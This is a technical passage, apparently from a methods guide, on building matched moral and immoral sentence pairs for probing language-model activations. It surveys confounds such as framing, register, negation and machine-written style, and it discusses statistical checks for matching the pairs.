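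| What the phrase is about | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conduct | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Other norms | 0.108 | not reported |
| Neutral matters | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Replacing "morally" with "typically" after a moral phrase removes 95% of the activation. Adding "morally" to a neutral phrase raises the activation from almost nothing to nearly the level of a phrase about other norms. The subject of the phrase makes some difference, since moral phrases score about 50% higher than neutral ones when both end in "morally". Without that word, both produce hardly any activation.

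The result held on the new pairs in all 14 sets of features. When the prompt ended with "morally", descriptive phrases produced 70% to 99% as much activation as moral phrases. The word's position also mattered. When the prompt began with "Morally speaking" and ended with "is", the typical activation on moral phrases was 18% of its usual level, barely more than the 16% without any moral word. Ending the prompt with "socially" gave 50%, and "ethically" gave 79%. These features mostly detect the word at the position where the researcher measures activation.

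This is less of a threat to a direction computed by subtracting one half of a pair from the other, because both halves end in the same word and its direct contribution cancels. It causes problems when a researcher compares moral pairs with controls in another frame, or collects good deeds from one source and bad deeds from another.

An identical frame can suit some pairs better than others. For example, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" is an odd way to begin a sentence. When the prompt ended in "morally", the typical gap in score between the halves of a pair, across the 14 models, was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other norms and 0.37 for descriptive pairs. Without the word, the gaps were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. The cue therefore sets moral pairs apart partly because it fits the other pairs badly. It is worth running every pair with and without the cue, because a result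 that appears only with it is weak evidence about moral content.

### What five blind raters checked

A script can check token counts, but it can't tell whether readers see a moral difference between the two halves of a pair, or whether they also see other differences. Liga and colleagues therefore asked five people to rate 242 of the 282 candidate pairs that had passed the mechanical checks. The raters did not know what kind of difference each pair was supposed to show, or that the pairs fell into groups. The order of the pairs and which half appeared on the left varied from rater to rater.

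For each pair, the raters chose the better half and said how much worse the other was. They then said whether the pair involved judging anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they gave separate ratings from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. A pair could score high on several of these.

The researchers fixed the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings:

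- At least four of the five raters had to choose the intended half as better.
- At least four had to see the intended kind of difference: moral, some other norm, or no judgment of conduct.
- The median moral rating had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for all others.
- Every rater had to answer the deciding questions, and no more than two could mark the pair as unclear.

This left 227 pairs: 80 of the 89 moral ones, 107 of the 113 about other norms and all 40 descriptive ones. In all 15 rejected pairs, too few raters saw the intended kind of difference, usually because another standard seemed just as relevant. No pair was rejected because raters preferred the wrong half. The surviving moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

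Liga and colleagues ran the models on every candidate, including the rejected ones, but did not look at the results until the list was final, so the results could not influence the selection. This avoids the risk Gardner and colleagues saw in editing examples while watching a model's answers.

Raters agreed almost perfectly on which half of a pair was better (0.977, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on how much worse the other half was (0.335). Matching pairs for seriousness would therefore require more than five raters or a clearer scale. The form also had no question about pleasantness. "Comforting" and "mocking" differ in tone as plainly as in morality, so these pairs control the text's form much better than its tone.

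### Negation on both sides

Adding "not" changes a text's length as well as its meaning, which is another reason to avoid it. An author who needs it can use it about equally often in the moral and immoral texts. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) does this with 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements. One statement in each pair negates the other, and the negation is sometimes the safe statement (denying that a group of people is inferior) and sometimes the harmful one. "Not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that labelled every statement containing "not" as harmful and the rest as safe would be right only 52.6% of the time.

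Balancing the word "not" across a dataset does not show whether a model uses its meaning. Sadiekh and colleagues tested this by replacing every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". They used a probe trained without labels for which statements are harmful. The probe takes the model's activations on two versions of each statement, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No", and gives each version a value p between 0 and 1. Training pushes the two values to add up to 1, with one of them close to 0.

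They then measured how far the probe contradicts itself on a pair:

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

The index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. When the "Yes" and "No" values for each statement sum to 1, "Yes" values of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one give an index of 0.20. "Yes" values of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77.

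In models with at least two billion parameters, replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average. Switching from strictly negated pairs to a mixed set that also included freely reworded ones changed it by only 0.07. The larger models' activations therefore seem to reflect what "not" does to a sentence. Smaller models provide little evidence either way, because the probe could seldom tell harmful from safe statements using their activations.

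The "ttt" control removes the negation but also makes the sentence ungrammatical, which could cause some of the change. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other random strings, but these have the same problem. In sentences with "is not", replacing "not" with "now" would remove the negation and leave a normal sentence with the same number of words.

Moral pairs can balance "not" across their two halves by including failures to act. The word appears in the moral half with "He did not read her diary" and in the immoral half with "He did not call the ambulance."

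### Who the sentence is about

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, measured how models' fairness judgments change when only the grammatical subject changes. They took 550 first-person sentences about what people deserve from the ETHICS benchmark, half of them fair claims and half unfair, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They made 26 variants of each sentence by changing the subject's person, number, name or gender, which gave 14,850 sentences including the originals. Nine models, all older than today's leading ones, labelled each sentence as fair or unfair.

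Every model labelled third-person sentences "fair" more often than second-person ones, with the largest gap, 36 percentage points, in LLaMA 3.2 3B. Plural subjects lowered the share of "fair" labels in eight of the nine models. Every model labelled sentences about men "fair" less often than sentences about women, by up to 14 points in Gemma 2 27B. Most models used the label most often for sentences about non-binary people. GPT-4o Mini labelled these "fair" 5 points more often than sentences about women and 10 points more often than sentences about men.

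The variants differ slightly in meaning, although Fernandes and colleagues describe them as equivalent. "I deserve a raise" is a claim for oneself, while "she deserves a raise" is an opinion about somebody else, and people may well treat the two differently. The gender markers also add words. First- and second-person sentences gain "as a man", "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person", which suggests that gender is relevant to the claim. In the third-person singular, the male version can use "he", while the non-binary version reads "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". Part of the non-binary effect could therefore come from the longer, less usual wording. The gap between men and women is harder to explain this way, because their markers have the same form.

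A mismatch in grammatical person is enough to change many verdicts. Personal stories of kindness often use "I" and reports of crimes usually use "he" or "they", so an author who takes the two halves of a pair from different sources can easily create this mismatch. Both halves should have the same subject, in the same person and number.

Changing a sentence's subject can also create new ambiguities. When Fernandes and colleagues put a doctor's claim to payment from a patient into the third person, the reason became "because he keeps him healthy and safe", where "he" could be either man. They named the patient Smith, and made the same change in every variant of that sentence. Likewise, a clarification that one half of any moral pair needs should go into both halves.

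### Two accounts of one event

Framing, in the everyday sense of the angle from which someone tells a story, has much larger effects than a pronoun. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) tested it with 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each event had a version sympathetic to the person who acted, a condemning version and an abstract one. It measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" as the answer to whether the conduct was justified.

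In Gemma 3 4B after instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the sympathetic version scored 12.18 higher than the condemning one on average. The median difference was 6.83, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 900. Nine other instruction-tuned models also gave more favourable verdicts on the sympathetic versions. Before instruction tuning, the same Gemma model showed almost no difference (0.04), yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished the two versions with 92% accuracy. So a probe may pick up a mismatch in framing that checking the model's answers won't reveal.

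The sympathetic and condemning versions often differ in facts as well as wording. In one case, the speaker in the sympathetic version is a man who destroys most of the world to save his people from extermination. The speaker in the condemning version is a refugee boy whom he crushes, and who knows nothing of any threat. Someone who read only one account could reasonably reach a different verdict from someone who read only the other. The change in the model's answer therefore isn't necessarily an error, and it doesn't show that wording alone matters.

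For ten events, the versions also matched in register, length and emotional vocabulary. The shift was still 10.78 and was positive for all ten. This is good evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, though from a very small sample. The shift presumably comes from the choice of facts and the point of view.

Replacing names with generic labels in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* events reduced the average shift from 8.96 to 6.19. This may be because the stories were in the model's training data, or because the labels made the texts less vivid.

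The narrator could reverse the effect. In 17 of the 100 events the sympathetic version scored lower than the condemning one, and 15 of those sympathetic versions were first-person accounts by the wrongdoer. An author who writes all the bad deeds as confessions would add the narrator's effect to every pair.

Both halves of a moral pair should have the same narrator and the same facts, except for the one fact that changes the verdict. If the immoral half mentions a victim's family, the moral half should mention the same family.

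### Rewriting a pair in two registers

The abstract versions in *Decoded but Unused* show that changing a text's register can easily change its content and length too. One event is the death of a servant who holds a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic version he holds it "until his mind was gone", while the abstract version calls him a "non-consenting agent with diminished cognitive capacity". The abstract wording is more formal, but it also adds that he did not consent. The abstract text is also only about half as long.

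A safer method is to finish the pair in one register first, and only then rewrite both halves together, making the same substitutions in each. This pair is about a woman who is selling her car:

| Register | Moral half | Immoral half |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | She told her mate that the brakes were shot before he bought her car | She told her mate that the brakes were shot after he bought her car |
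| Formal | She informed her friend that the brakes were defective before he purchased her vehicle | She informed her friend that the brakes were defective after he purchased her vehicle |

All four sentences have 14 words. The sentences within each row differ only in using "before" or "after", and neither word is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Five words change between the rows ("told", "mate", "shot", "bought" and "car"), in the same way in both halves.

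Each substitution has to leave the facts unchanged. "Colleague" would sound more formal than "friend", but it would describe a different relationship and perhaps a weaker duty to warn him. Describing the brakes as "in need of attention" would sound official, but it would make them seem less dangerous. Legal terms are worse, because many of them include a judgment of the act. "Unlawfully appropriated" is a formal way to say that someone took a bicycle, and no formal phrase for giving it back is equally loaded.

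Pairing the casual moral sentence with the formal immoral one is a mistake because they differ in six words, only one of which concerns right and wrong. This mismatch can happen by accident if the bad deeds come from court reports and the good ones from personal anecdotes.

With all four versions, a researcher can also measure the effect of register. Let C and F stand for casual and formal, and M and I for moral and immoral, so that h_CM is the model's activation on the casual moral sentence. Averaged over many such sets:

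moral difference = ½[(h_CM − h_CI) + (h_FM − h_FI)]

register difference = ½[(h_FM − h_CM) + (h_FI − h_CI)]

interaction = (h_FM − h_FI) − (h_CM − h_CI)

Register cancels in the moral difference because each register appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The interaction measures how much the moral difference depends on register. If it is close to zero, a direction from casual pairs should also work on formal text. If it is large, the model represents the same late warning differently in the two registers, and a researcher should not expect a direction from one to work on the other.

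Writing every pair in a single register takes less work and removes the confound just as well. Liga and colleagues in effect did this by using only short, plain phrases. But the pairs then can't be used to test whether a result holds for other kinds of writing.

Whatever the design, readers who are sensitive to tone and register in the language should check that both halves of each pair sound equally formal. The five people who rated the pairs for Liga and colleagues had used English regularly for six to ten years, but none was a native speaker. Such raters can tell comforting from mocking, but they might be less likely to notice that "her mate" is casual British English.

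## What goes wrong when a language model writes the pairs?

Pairs that meet all these conditions are slow to write by hand, and a language model can produce thousands of pairs in an afternoon. However, a model's mistakes are more regular than a person's. In the notation used earlier, these regular mistakes go into b, which doesn't average out over many pairs the way e_i does, and e_i is where most of a person's odd choices go.

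Suppose a researcher asks a model to rewrite "He kept the wallet he found on the bus" so that it describes a right act, changing as little as possible. A good answer is "He returned the wallet he found on the bus". The table shows invented examples of worse answers the model might give.

| What goes wrong | Possible output |
|---|---|
| The edit is too small to change the verdict | "He kept the purse he found on the bus" |
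| The new text is neutral instead of moral | "He noticed a wallet on the bus" |
| The model refuses | No usable text, most likely when the request is to make a right act wrong |
| The model adds something nobody asked for | "He returned the wallet he found on the bus, and its grateful owner hugged him" |
| The same phrase recurs in many pairs | "He made sure the wallet he found on the bus reached its rightful owner" |
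| The style shows that a model wrote it | "Upon discovering a wallet on the bus, he promptly returned it" |

### Rewrites that miss the opposite label

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human and machine edits for sexism and hate speech, two labels close to morality. They took the human edits from earlier datasets and had three systems edit the same texts: Polyjuice (a version of GPT-2 trained to write all kinds of counterfactuals), Flan-T5 (a small open model that follows instructions) and ChatGPT.

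The systems failed to rewrite some texts. Polyjuice returned nothing for 553 of the 1,244 sexist texts, and Flan-T5 returned about 100 of them unchanged. ChatGPT missed only 2 of these, but it missed 174 of the 12,262 texts in the hate-speech collection. When asked for hateful text, it sometimes gave a stock refusal and sometimes complied with the same prompt. ChatGPT's gaps did little harm because they affected about 1.4% of both the hateful texts and the others. They would matter more if a model refused mainly requests about the most serious wrongs. The collection would then have many texts about theft and few about assault, and a direction computed from it might respond poorly to violence.

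Other edits were too small. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sweeping claim about the sexes. In the sexist texts, Flan-T5 changed slightly more tokens on average than people did (2.6 versus 2.4), so the number of changed words doesn't fully explain such failures. People more often changed the words that mattered.

ChatGPT changed far more, 11.6 tokens on average, and sometimes replaced an opinion with a statement of having none. It rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" as "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers". Deleting "female" would also have removed the sexism, and it would have kept the dislike. The same kind of edit to moral text would turn "She mocked the new boy's accent" into "She had no opinion about the new boy's accent", which gives the researcher a pair that contrasts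 wrong with neutral instead of wrong with right.

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 rewrites from each system for each task, without seeing the originals. Overall, 57% of the sexism rewrites and 70% of the hate speech rewrites had kept the original label. ChatGPT failed in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech, so the other two systems failed in about 79% and 84% on average.

Sen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original texts plus the edited versions and tested them on text from other sources. Human edits worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's close behind, and a mix of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. The comparison somewhat favours the human edits, because the earlier researchers had removed invalid ones, while Sen and colleagues kept the failed machine edits to see how a pipeline without human checks would do.

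Failed edits make existing confounds worse. If a fraction f of the pairs has no moral difference, the average difference becomes

v = (1 − f)m + b

so the moral part shrinks while the confound stays the same. Take pairs that differ by two units of morality and one of tone, which gives a cosine of 0.89 with the moral axis. If 42% of the edits fail but still differ in tone, the moral part falls to 1.16 and the cosine to 0.76.

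### Flip rates in 2025 and 2026

Later studies measured how often newer models flip a label, though these models are well behind today's strongest. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, used two methods to prompt five open models, from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3 70B, to edit film-review sentences, news items and inference examples. Then 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edits. By these labels, 42% to 73% of the sentiment edits and 62% to 87% of the news edits succeeded, depending on the model and method. Every inference edit in the samples counted as a success, which is surprisingly uniform given that the raters' agreement was only moderate (0.55).

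*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a loop to retry failed edits. One model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label isn't the intended one, the first model gets feedback and revises its edit. The loop stops at the first success because further revision sometimes undid a successful edit. The table shows the percentage of edits that changed BERT's label after a single plain request and after the loop, with the editing model's own written criticism as feedback.

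| Generator | Film reviews, one request | Film reviews, loop | News topics, one request | News topics, loop | Inference, one request | Inference, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 58.5 | 98.4 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 40.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.4 | 98.0 | 16.4 | 73.2 | 52.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4 | 99.6 | 41.6 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 68.0 |

(The inference columns cover edits to the hypothesis.)

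These gains are large, but BERT is a poor substitute for human judges. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used it to judge sentiment edits, its flip rate was 17 to 37 percentage points higher than people's in nine of ten combinations of model and method. (Their paper defines the gaps with the opposite sign, but that would put some judges' flip rates above 100%.) The near-perfect scores on film reviews may therefore be too high.

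The loop also selects for any wording that changes BERT's answer, even if it wouldn't change a reader's. If a researcher ran such a loop until a moral classifier's label changed, the pairs would end up containing many of the cues that classifier relies on.

The loop has had little human evaluation. Three people rated edits of ten news items on a six-point scale, and gave the loop 5.1 for overall satisfaction and the single request 2.9. They rated how complete, satisfying and feasible the edits were, so the ratings don't measure how many labels flipped.

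The loop's edits were less successful as training data. Wang, Wang and Feldhus describe human edits as only marginally better for training classifiers, which is true for film reviews but not for inference data with edited hypotheses. On the inference data, a classifier trained with human edits scored 58.4% on ordinary examples, and the best result with the loop's edits was 44.1%. On human-edited examples, the scores were 57.0% and 36.9%. OLMo 2 7B wrote the machine edits here, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

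Giving a model a list of words to change doesn't guarantee a small edit. Wang, Wang and Feldhus gave models the words that most influenced BERT's label, but the models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only those words.

### Drift in tone, formality and length

A rewrite that flips the label may change other properties too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured such changes using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the revisions.

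| Property | Instruction to the model | Change in human revisions | Change in model revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | General revision | Typically under 5% | +37% to +54% |
| Negative words | General revision | Typically under 5% | +24% to +38% |
| Adjectives | Minimal edits | Typically under 5% | +40% to +87% |
| Pronouns | Minimal edits | Typically under 5% | −31% to −56% |

The last two rows show a shift towards formal, impersonal prose, although the instruction was to make only necessary corrections. Even a narrower request, to correct the grammar, didn't prevent changes of meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

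Abdulhai and colleagues also represented each draft as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Human revisions moved the essays slightly and in many directions, but all three models moved them much further and in roughly the same direction. If a model edited only one half of each moral pair, a shared shift like this would become part of b.

If the model rewrites both halves of a pair and they drift equally, the drift cancels out. Tone might not drift equally, because the models added both positive and negative words. A model could call a good deed "heartfelt" and a bad one "callous", which would widen the difference in tone between the halves.

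Other models change texts in different ways. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 improved argumentative texts, it tended to make them more neutral. Average positivity fell slightly, from 13.2% to 11.4%, and texts that became clearly more negative outnumbered those that became clearly more positive (46% against 27%). The texts became shorter overall, but their sentences became longer.

None of these measurements covers moral text. It is still unknown how much tone, formality and length drift when a model rewrites descriptions of right and wrong acts, so a researcher has to measure the drift in the pairs themselves.

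### Recurring phrases

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had language models recreate part of the inference dataset that Kaushik's workers had edited. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions originally given to crowd workers. For each of about 44,500 image captions in the training set, the models wrote one sentence that followed from the caption, one that might be true and one that contradicted it.

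A BERT classifier that saw only the new sentence, not the caption, correctly labelled 86% to 96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the sentences written by people. The models' text therefore contained stronger artifacts than the human text, which was already known to have them.

One cause was that each model reused a few easy solutions. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a swimming pool, as when "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" became "Two women are swimming in a pool". "Swimming" occurs in 16,281 of its sentences, 92% of which are contradictions, and in about a third of all its contradictions. Mistral often had people sitting on a bench instead.

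Each of these sentences can be a valid contradiction. When Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 93% for the human dataset. Reading pairs one at a time will not expose such an artifact, because the fault is the repetition across pairs. A model asked for thousands of wrong acts could easily overuse a phrase in the same way, such as "for personal gain" or "behind her back".

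The examples in a prompt can make a model repeat particular words or subjects. Llama 2 used "Someone" in 4,092 sentences, nearly all in the category of things that might be true, and the prompt's example for that category contained the word. Similarly, if a prompt for moral pairs illustrates wrongdoing with a stolen bicycle, the model may write too many pairs about bicycles.

### Machine style on one side of the pair

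The most damaging design combines text by people on one side with text by a model on the other. Suppose a researcher collects confessions from an internet forum and has a model turn each into a good deed:

| Immoral half, by a person | Moral half, by a model |
|---|---|
| "told my sister id watch her kid then went to the pub" | "I told my sister I would watch her child, and I arrived early." |
| "ate my flatmates leftovers and blamed the dog" | "I saved my flatmate's leftovers, and I labelled them carefully." |

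If every pair looks like this, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by checking whether the text begins with a capital letter, even on held-out pairs, because they have the same fault. But it will label "drove 3 hrs to sit with my mate after his dad died" immoral and "I emptied the charity box, and I concealed the money in my coat" moral. A script can correct capitals and punctuation, but it can't remove every trace of how models write.

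A simple probe can detect those traces in a language model's hidden states. Liang and Li (2026) tested this in *Steer-to-Detect*, using human-written abstracts, essays, news articles and reports, along with revisions of them by newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the originals and revisions through Llama 3 8B and trained logistic regression on its averaged activations. The table gives the probability that a random revision scores higher than a random original, where guessing would give 0.5.

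| Share of sentences revised | Generator seen in training | Generator not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| About 75% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Researchers use nearly the same procedure to look for morality in activations, so a probe trained on the forum pairs could easily learn authorship instead. Liang and Li used whole documents, and detection in their other tests generally improved with length, so the signal in a single sentence is probably much weaker.

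Even a weak signal can bias a direction. Suppose machine style shifts a sentence by half a standard deviation along some axis. A classifier using that shift would label single sentences correctly just 60% of the time. But averaged over 400 independent pairs, the shift would be about seven times its standard error, so it would become a stable part of the direction.

Who writes which half determines how much of the style remains. Let s_M be the style a model adds when it writes a moral half, and s_I the style it adds when it writes an immoral one, both relative to human text. Leaving other confounds aside, the average difference is

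- m + s_M if the model only turns people's immoral texts into moral ones
- m + ½(s_M − s_I) if it edits equally many human texts in each direction
- m + (s_M − s_I) if it writes both halves

Style that the model adds regardless of content cancels in the last two designs, but differences in how it writes about right and wrong acts remain, such as softening a crime or praising a kindness. Editing human text in both directions halves this remainder if s_M and s_I are the same as when the model writes both halves. But a model that writes both halves together can reuse its own wording, which may reduce the difference between s_M and s_I, so the formulas alone don't show which design is better.

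### One model as writer, filter and judge

Because few researchers can read thousands of pairs, many have a model do part of the checking. Reblitz-Richardson used one to help filter the 1,200 pairs that include "betrayed" and "greeted", checking whether each pair read naturally and whether its neutral half was neutral. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) describes a more automated process for moral dilemmas. GPT-4o scored generated scenarios on 20 questions about whether they followed the writing rules, and the scores helped decide which 1,079 entered the dataset. An author graded 10% of the dilemmas, and GPT-4o agreed with over 92% of the grades. That figure means little unless we know how often the author found a fault, because a judge that passed everything would agree just as often if 92% of the author's grades were passes.

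A model that agrees with people about ordinary moral text may still misjudge minimal edits. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words or a single letter in each. Four of them are below, where negative ratings mean immoral and positive ratings mean moral.

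| Scenario and change | People, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, changed to "shave" | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator before an elderly "neighbor" gets in, changed to "mosquito" | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves", changed to "food for their children" | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
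| Copying a classmate's exam "answer sheet", changed to "notes" | −2.24, −1.27 | −3.80, −2.37 |

GPT-4o mini's ratings changed when the answer sheet became notes, but barely changed for the other three edits. Today's models would probably do better on the mosquito example. But matched pairs depend on edits like those in the first three rows, and a filter that misses them would reject good pairs and accept bad ones.

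Using the same model to write and to filter is worse, because it may miss its own mistakes. Suppose 42% of a model's edits fail and the judge accepts 90% of the successful ones. A judge that accepts only 20% of the failures reduces their share in the final set to 14%. A judge that shares the writer's misunderstandings and accepts 80% of them leaves it at 39%, so the filtering achieves almost nothing. (The acceptance rates are invented.)

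Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found a gap of this kind. With one of their prompting methods, Llama 3 70B counted about 86% of its own sentiment edits as successful, while people counted 42%. Mistral Large, from another developer, counted 74%. Across the whole study, judges agreed with people most often when they came from a different model family and had not been trained on the dataset. Even the best judge differed from the human figure by about 23 percentage points on average.

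If the model under study also writes or rates the pairs, its activations may separate the two sides very well simply because the pairs follow its own idea of morality. Such pairs could be useful for studying what the model means by "wrong", but good separation wouldn't show that its idea matches anyone else's.

Model-written text sometimes passes human checks. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated short moral scenarios by GPT-5 mini and the human-written scenarios on which they were modelled. The model's scenarios averaged 3.31 and the human-written ones 3.45, a difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But similar average ratings don't rule out a recognisable style, so mixing the two kinds of scenario would be safe only if the moral and immoral sides contained the same proportion of each.

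Researchers can also check whether processing damages one side of the pairs more than the other. Cho and colleagues had 11 models repair sentences that contained deliberate grammatical errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each repair still described the original scenario. The success rate didn't differ significantly between moral, neutral and immoral sentences. This comparison is more useful for matched pairs than an overall success rate, though here too a single model was the only judge.

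### A procedure for generating pairs

A researcher should first decide what may change and write the limits into the prompt. The prompts for editing ethical dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) allow one morally irrelevant detail to change and cap the change at 10% of the tokens. A prompt for moral pairs should instead allow only one morally relevant detail to change, and it can use the same kind of cap. It should also name the confounds to avoid. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* remedied the skewed age direction by asking for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person". Examples in the prompt should vary from request to request, so that their words don't become more common on one side of the pairs.

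The model should write both halves in one reply. The safest format is a shared sentence with a gap, such as "He ___ the wallet he found on the bus", and two fillers, "returned" and "kept". A script then assembles the halves, so everything outside the gap is identical. The model can still add an extra detail, such as a grateful owner, to one of the fillers, but limiting the fillers' length makes that harder.

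The model should write the moral version first in half of the requests and the immoral version first in the other half, because the second version is in effect an edit of the first. If the originals come from people instead, the researcher needs equal numbers of moral and immoral ones.

Using several models is better than using one, provided that each writes both halves of its own pairs. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) describes pooling requests from GPT-4 and Gemini to vary phrasing and style. Pooling dilutes phrases that any one model overuses, but not patterns that models share. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, so the models they used had much in common.

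If a model refuses to write one half of a pair or leaves it out, the researcher should discard the other half and record the topic. Another model or a person can then write a replacement about the same kind of wrongdoing, so that the collection doesn't drift towards minor offences.

Finally, people should label the halves blind. Each rater sees only one half of any pair, shuffled with halves of other pairs, without knowing who wrote it or which label the researcher intended. Several raters should read each text. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that people who checked rewritten claims agreed that rewriting rarely changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims' meanings had changed.

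When there are too many pairs to check them all, a random sample can give an upper bound on the failure rate. If a fraction f of the pairs has wrong labels, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A sample of 100 pairs with no failures therefore makes a failure rate above 3% unlikely, and a sample of 300 with none makes a rate above 1% unlikely. If the sample contains failures, people should read the remaining pairs too.

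## How can one check that the pairs are matched?

A set of pairs can have every label right and still be badly matched in tone, length or wording. Checking the matching takes four steps:

1. Measure each nuisance property (anything besides moral valence that might differ between the halves) and report the average difference within pairs.
2. Try to predict the label from those properties alone.
3. Compare the moral direction with a direction for sentiment.
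4. Test the moral direction on new pairs with different wording and different confounds.

The first two steps need only the texts. A researcher should finish them before looking at any activations, while it is still safe to drop or rewrite pairs.

### Measuring the differences

A script can count tokens exactly. Pleasantness and formality need ratings from people who don't know what the pairs are for, like the raters in the study by Liga and colleagues.

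Many researchers then run a significance test on the ratings, get a p-value above 0.05 and report that the two sides "did not differ". *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (Sassenhagen and Alday, 2016) surveyed a neurolinguistics journal for this habit. It found 86 articles that described known properties of their materials or participants. In 58 of these, the researchers ran significance tests on the properties, and in 47 of the 58 they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups matched.

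Sassenhagen and Alday object to checking the match with a significance test, because such a test is for drawing conclusions about a population from a random sample. A researcher with 200 pairs wants to know about those 200, not about all the pairs someone might have written. If the moral halves are rated 0.4 points more pleasant on average, that is the difference, and a p-value adds nothing to it. The test also checks whether a difference exists, but the researcher needs to know whether it is large enough to affect the results. With few items, the test will often miss a difference that large.

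The last objection is easy to see in numbers. For paired texts the test statistic is

t = d√n

where n is the number of pairs and d is the average difference within pairs, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose the moral halves are more pleasant by d = 0.3.

| Pairs | d | t | Significant at 5%? | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.34 | No | −0.17 to 0.77 |
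| 200 | 0.3 | 4.24 | Yes | 0.16 to 0.44 |

The bias is the same size in both sets and distorts the average direction equally, but the small set passes the test and the large one fails. The researcher with 200 pairs could pass by discarding 180 at random, without correcting the bias. With 2,000 pairs, even a trivial difference of 0.05 would be significant.

The intervals are more informative, since the one for 20 pairs shows that the difference could be as large as 0.77. But an interval is also an inferential statistic, so it has to estimate something uncertain. These intervals describe the process that wrote the pairs, which matters if the same author or prompt will write more. Politzer-Ahles and Chen, in *You don't need t- or F-tests*, allow a similar exception for judging a matching procedure. For ratings of a fixed set, the uncertainty comes from the choice of raters, so the researcher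 should resample the raters to get the interval. For token counts in that set, the average and the spread are enough.

Politzer-Ahles and Chen also show how a non-significant difference can produce a false result. In their example, 36 nouns average 8.3 letters and 36 verbs average 7.7 (p = 0.372). They simulated experiments in which reaction times depended on word length and not on whether the word was a noun or a verb. In each simulated dataset they present, the difference in length was not significant but the difference in reaction time was significant or nearly so, and a researcher who trusted the length test would have wrongly attributed that difference to grammar.

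It helps to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, for example a tenth of the difference in tone found in unmatched pairs. The report should give the difference in rating points as well as d, because d can be large even when the difference in points is small. This can happen because the halves of a minimal pair share most of their words, so their ratings tend to rise and fall together and the differences vary little from pair to pair.

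Both papers recommend including the nuisance property in the final analysis. With pairs, this can be done by fitting a line to the differences:

s_i = α + β·t_i + error

Here s_i is how much higher the moral half of pair i scores along the direction than the immoral half, and t_i is how much more pleasant it is. The intercept α estimates the moral difference for a pair with equal tone. If the moral half is much more pleasant in every pair, α is extrapolated beyond the data, and noise in the pleasantness ratings will leave some of the tone effect in α.

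### Predicting the label without the model

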